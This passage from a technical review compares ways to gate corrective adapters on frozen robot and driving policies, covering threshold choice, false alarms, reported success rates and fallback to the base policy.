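| Inserting a marker | 3/12 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Stacking cups | 2/12 | 3/12 | 8/12 |
| All | 12/36 (33.3%) | 11/36 (30.6%) | 27/36 (75.0%) |

Over all three tasks, the rise from 12 to 27 successes is too large to attribute to chance, although the marker result alone could be luck. Imitation lowered successes on the trays from 7 to 3 but slightly raised them on the other two tasks, so it made no difference overall. The drop on the trays could also be chance. If it is real, it shows that a gate alone isn't enough, because the imitating network used the same gate as ARC and could do harm only while that gate was open.

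The imitating network could also move all seven joints freely, so its lower success may not come from imitation alone. The researchers trained a second imitating network with ARC's restricted movements but compared it with ARC only on recorded states. Its typical correction was 0.52 degrees, compared with 0.14 degrees for ARC, and their corrections often differed in direction. It is unknown whether this second network would also have succeeded less often than ARC.

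ARC's gate was only moderately accurate. In marker attempts left out of its training, it detected 17 of 36 correction onsets (47%, with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 63%). During practice, it was open 8.5% of the time with the marker and 21.3% with the cups. It also opened in all ten unaided attempts, although the frozen policies sometimes succeed without help. The gate therefore seems to mark the delicate part of the task more than it predicts failure, and ARC relies on its corrections being harmless when the frozen policy would have succeeded without them.

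ARC's way of setting its threshold would be risky for a driving policy. ARC maximises r − f, so a one-point rise in false alarms counts the same as a one-point fall in detection. This equal weighting is right only if p·G equals (1 − p)·H in the formula above. With the example's numbers, a one-point rise in false alarms does 16.5 times as much harm as a one-point fall in detection, so the gate should open much less readily. ARC's policies failed in two thirds of trials, so opening the gate too often mattered less there.

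### Opening too often and too rarely

*FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested several thresholds on a real robot arm. Its policy plans movements once a second and predicts the forces on the arm. Ten times a second, a small residual network compares those forces with the measured ones and corrects the rest of the plan if its gate is open. The network learned from 20 episodes per task in which a person intervened. Half of each training batch came from moments without an intervention, labelled with zero correction and a closed gate.

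The gate opens when the network's output exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 were tested on peeling a cucumber and wiping a vase. The success rate was lower at the small thresholds, which let the network disturb movements that were already working. It was best or nearly best at 0.8 and fell at 0.99, which kept the gate closed during some failures.

The differences were small. Across the two tasks, the policy succeeded in 29 of 40 trials without corrections, 32 with corrections always on, and 36 with the gate threshold at 0.8. The gate's four extra successes over always-on corrections could easily be due to chance, so the sweep supports the expected pattern but doesn't establish which threshold is best.

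A threshold that works on one robot may also be wrong for another, because training on equal numbers of moments with and without interventions makes interventions look more common than they are. If the network's output is an accurate probability for that balanced mixture, but only 1% of real inputs are rare, an output of 0.8 corresponds to a true probability of about 4%. For the gate to open only when the true probability is above one in seven, as in the earlier example, the threshold would need to be about 0.94.

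FAWAM also improved success both with and without disturbances. In ordinary trials, its gated corrections raised success from 59 to 68 out of 80, and all four tasks improved. When the researchers disturbed the task partway through, for example by tilting the board the robot was erasing, success rose from 3 to 16 out of 20. This is close to selective improvement, but the original policy also failed in about a quarter of the ordinary trials, and the study doesn't report whether any trial that used to succeed now failed.

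### Tests under normal conditions

The strongest guarantee comes from a gate that measures the problem directly. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) uses an adapter to correct a robot's commands when its motors overheat or lose power. The gate is a fixed formula based on motor temperature, current and voltage. It is exactly zero when all three are within a normal band, so the robot receives the frozen policy's command unchanged. In 60 pairs of simulated episodes under normal conditions, the robot's movements were identical with and without the adapter.

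Once the gate opens, nothing guarantees that the correction will help. Average success under stress rose in all 18 combinations of policy and task, but success fell in some individual conditions. One block-stacking policy's success rate fell from 11% to 1% at low voltage, where the gate opened correctly but the correction was bad. On a physical arm with cool motors, all 20 trials succeeded with or without the adapter. With two hot joints, the adapter raised the number of successes from 14 to 17 out of 20.

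A driving policy could use a similar gate for faults that its car can measure, such as a failing brake actuator. But no sensor detects a work zone as directly as a thermometer measures motor temperature, so a gate for cones has to use image recognition.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that opens when performance falls. A frozen policy controls simulated walking or running robots, and a residual network learns corrections while the robot moves. The gate stays near zero while a running average of the reward is close to its normal level, and opens gradually if the reward stays low. For one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the average return rose from 3,612 to 7,239 when the motors were weakened, and changed by less than 0.5% when there was no fault.

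That is encouraging, but the researchers call this gate a diagnostic, so the results with faults may come from a version without it. They report the no-fault test for only one robot. On two others, the corrected policy did worse than the frozen one under some of the most severe faults. This kind of gate also can't start the correction until performance falls. A simulated robot can stumble for a second first, but a car in a work zone may hit something in that time.

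### Detecting unusual actions

A gate can also open when the frozen policy's action looks unlike an expert's. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a flow model to turn random noise into an expert-like action for a given image. Running the model backwards turns an expert-like action into a vector that resembles ordinary noise, and an unusual action into a longer vector. An action's score is the squared length of its vector.

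To choose a threshold, they score n expert actions that they kept out of training. For a new action, they compute

(1 + number of those scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

and the gate opens if the result is at most 0.005. If a new expert action comes from the same distribution as the n examples, the gate opens on it at most 0.5% of the time. The method needs at least 199 examples, because otherwise the result can never be as low as 0.005.

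This guarantee limits false alarms on expert actions, but a frozen policy can succeed with actions that no expert would choose. It also doesn't ensure that the gate detects errors. Sun and colleagues corrupted the actions of a nearly perfect simulated policy in four ways. The gate opened on 0.3% of uncorrupted actions and 76% of corrupted ones. It detected every action with added random noise but only 34% of those that repeated the previous action, though some of the repeated actions may still have been suitable. A driving policy that follows painted lane lines into a work zone may also produce an action that looks ordinary.

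They also measured how much the gate affected success. The flow-based correction below is the better of their two at preserving weak cues about what the policy intends to do:

| Task | No correction | Residual, always on | Flow-based, always on | Flow-based, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering between pillars | 40.6% | 38.4% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Placing a can | 44.2% | 55.9% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
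| Entering a code | 48.5% | 53.8% | 67.2% | 67.9% |

The ordinary residual made the first task slightly worse, even though its training had included all four kinds of error. Gating the first flow-based correction added 0.7 to 3.9 points. With the second flow-based method, gating made no difference on one task and lowered success by one or two points on the others. Both flow-based methods keep the corrected action close to the proposed one, so false alarms probably do little harm. When H is small, the false-alarm rate hardly affects the result, so a harmless correction can partly make up for a poor gate.

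### Gates based on location or hidden states

Choosing an adapter by location, as CLAP does with its prompts, guarantees that the frozen policy runs unchanged on every road without an adapter. Inside a mapped segment, the adapter is on for every frame, so both r and f are 100%. If a fifth of those frames are rare, the overall result improves only if the average gain per rare frame is more than four times the average harm per common frame.

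Conditional activation steering puts the gate inside the network. Researchers developed it for language models, for example to make a model refuse one kind of request and answer the rest as before. At a chosen layer, the software measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and a condition direction c, then computes

h′ = h + g·s·v,

where g is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, v is a fixed steering vector and s is its strength. If the gate stays closed, every later layer computes exactly what it would have computed without steering. If it opens, the same vector applies each time, which suits a general change such as slowing down better than one that depends on the layout of the cones.

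A driving team could combine this kind of gate with a soft prompt, using a direction like CLAP's d* to decide when to activate the prompt rather than as a training target for it. If the policy has a causal mask, it could process the image, check the gate and only then insert the prompt, with almost no extra computation. But the gate's accuracy would depend on how well that direction separates rare frames from common ones, which nobody has yet measured on held-out frames.

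### Falling back on the base policy

The gates above are meant to recognise rare inputs. A more direct approach is to predict whether a correction would improve the outcome. *CereVLA* (2026) uses one module to propose a correction and another to predict the consequences of acting with and without it. The second module's predictions determine whether the correction is kept. The argument for separating the modules is that a correction can match an expert's and still not help the robot finish its task. However, the predictions may be poor in the unfamiliar situations where the frozen policy fails.

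Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, a method from reinforcement learning, falls back on the base policy wherever there is too little data to judge a change. It counts how often each action appears in each state in the recorded data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the base policy. It can redistribute the remaining probability among actions with enough data.

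Suppose that at one junction the base policy slows down with probability 60%, keeps its speed with probability 30% and changes lanes with probability 10%. The data contain 200 examples of slowing down, 150 of keeping speed and three of changing lanes, and N is 50. The probability of changing lanes stays at 10%, even if those three examples had good outcomes. The other 90% goes to slowing down or keeping speed, whichever has the higher estimated value.

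With high probability, the new policy's expected return is then at most a small margin below the base policy's, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. None of the other gates here guarantees anything about the result of a whole episode. But the proof assumes a finite set of states that someone can count, and a camera almost never records the same image twice. A driving team would have to group similar images or estimate the counts with another model, and the guarantee would depend on that step. The guarantee also covers only the average return, not the return on common inputs separately.

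The fallback also helps least on rare cases, where repairs are most needed, because those cases usually have little data. The method therefore tends to leave the base policy's mistakes in place until the team has recorded enough examples of better behavior.
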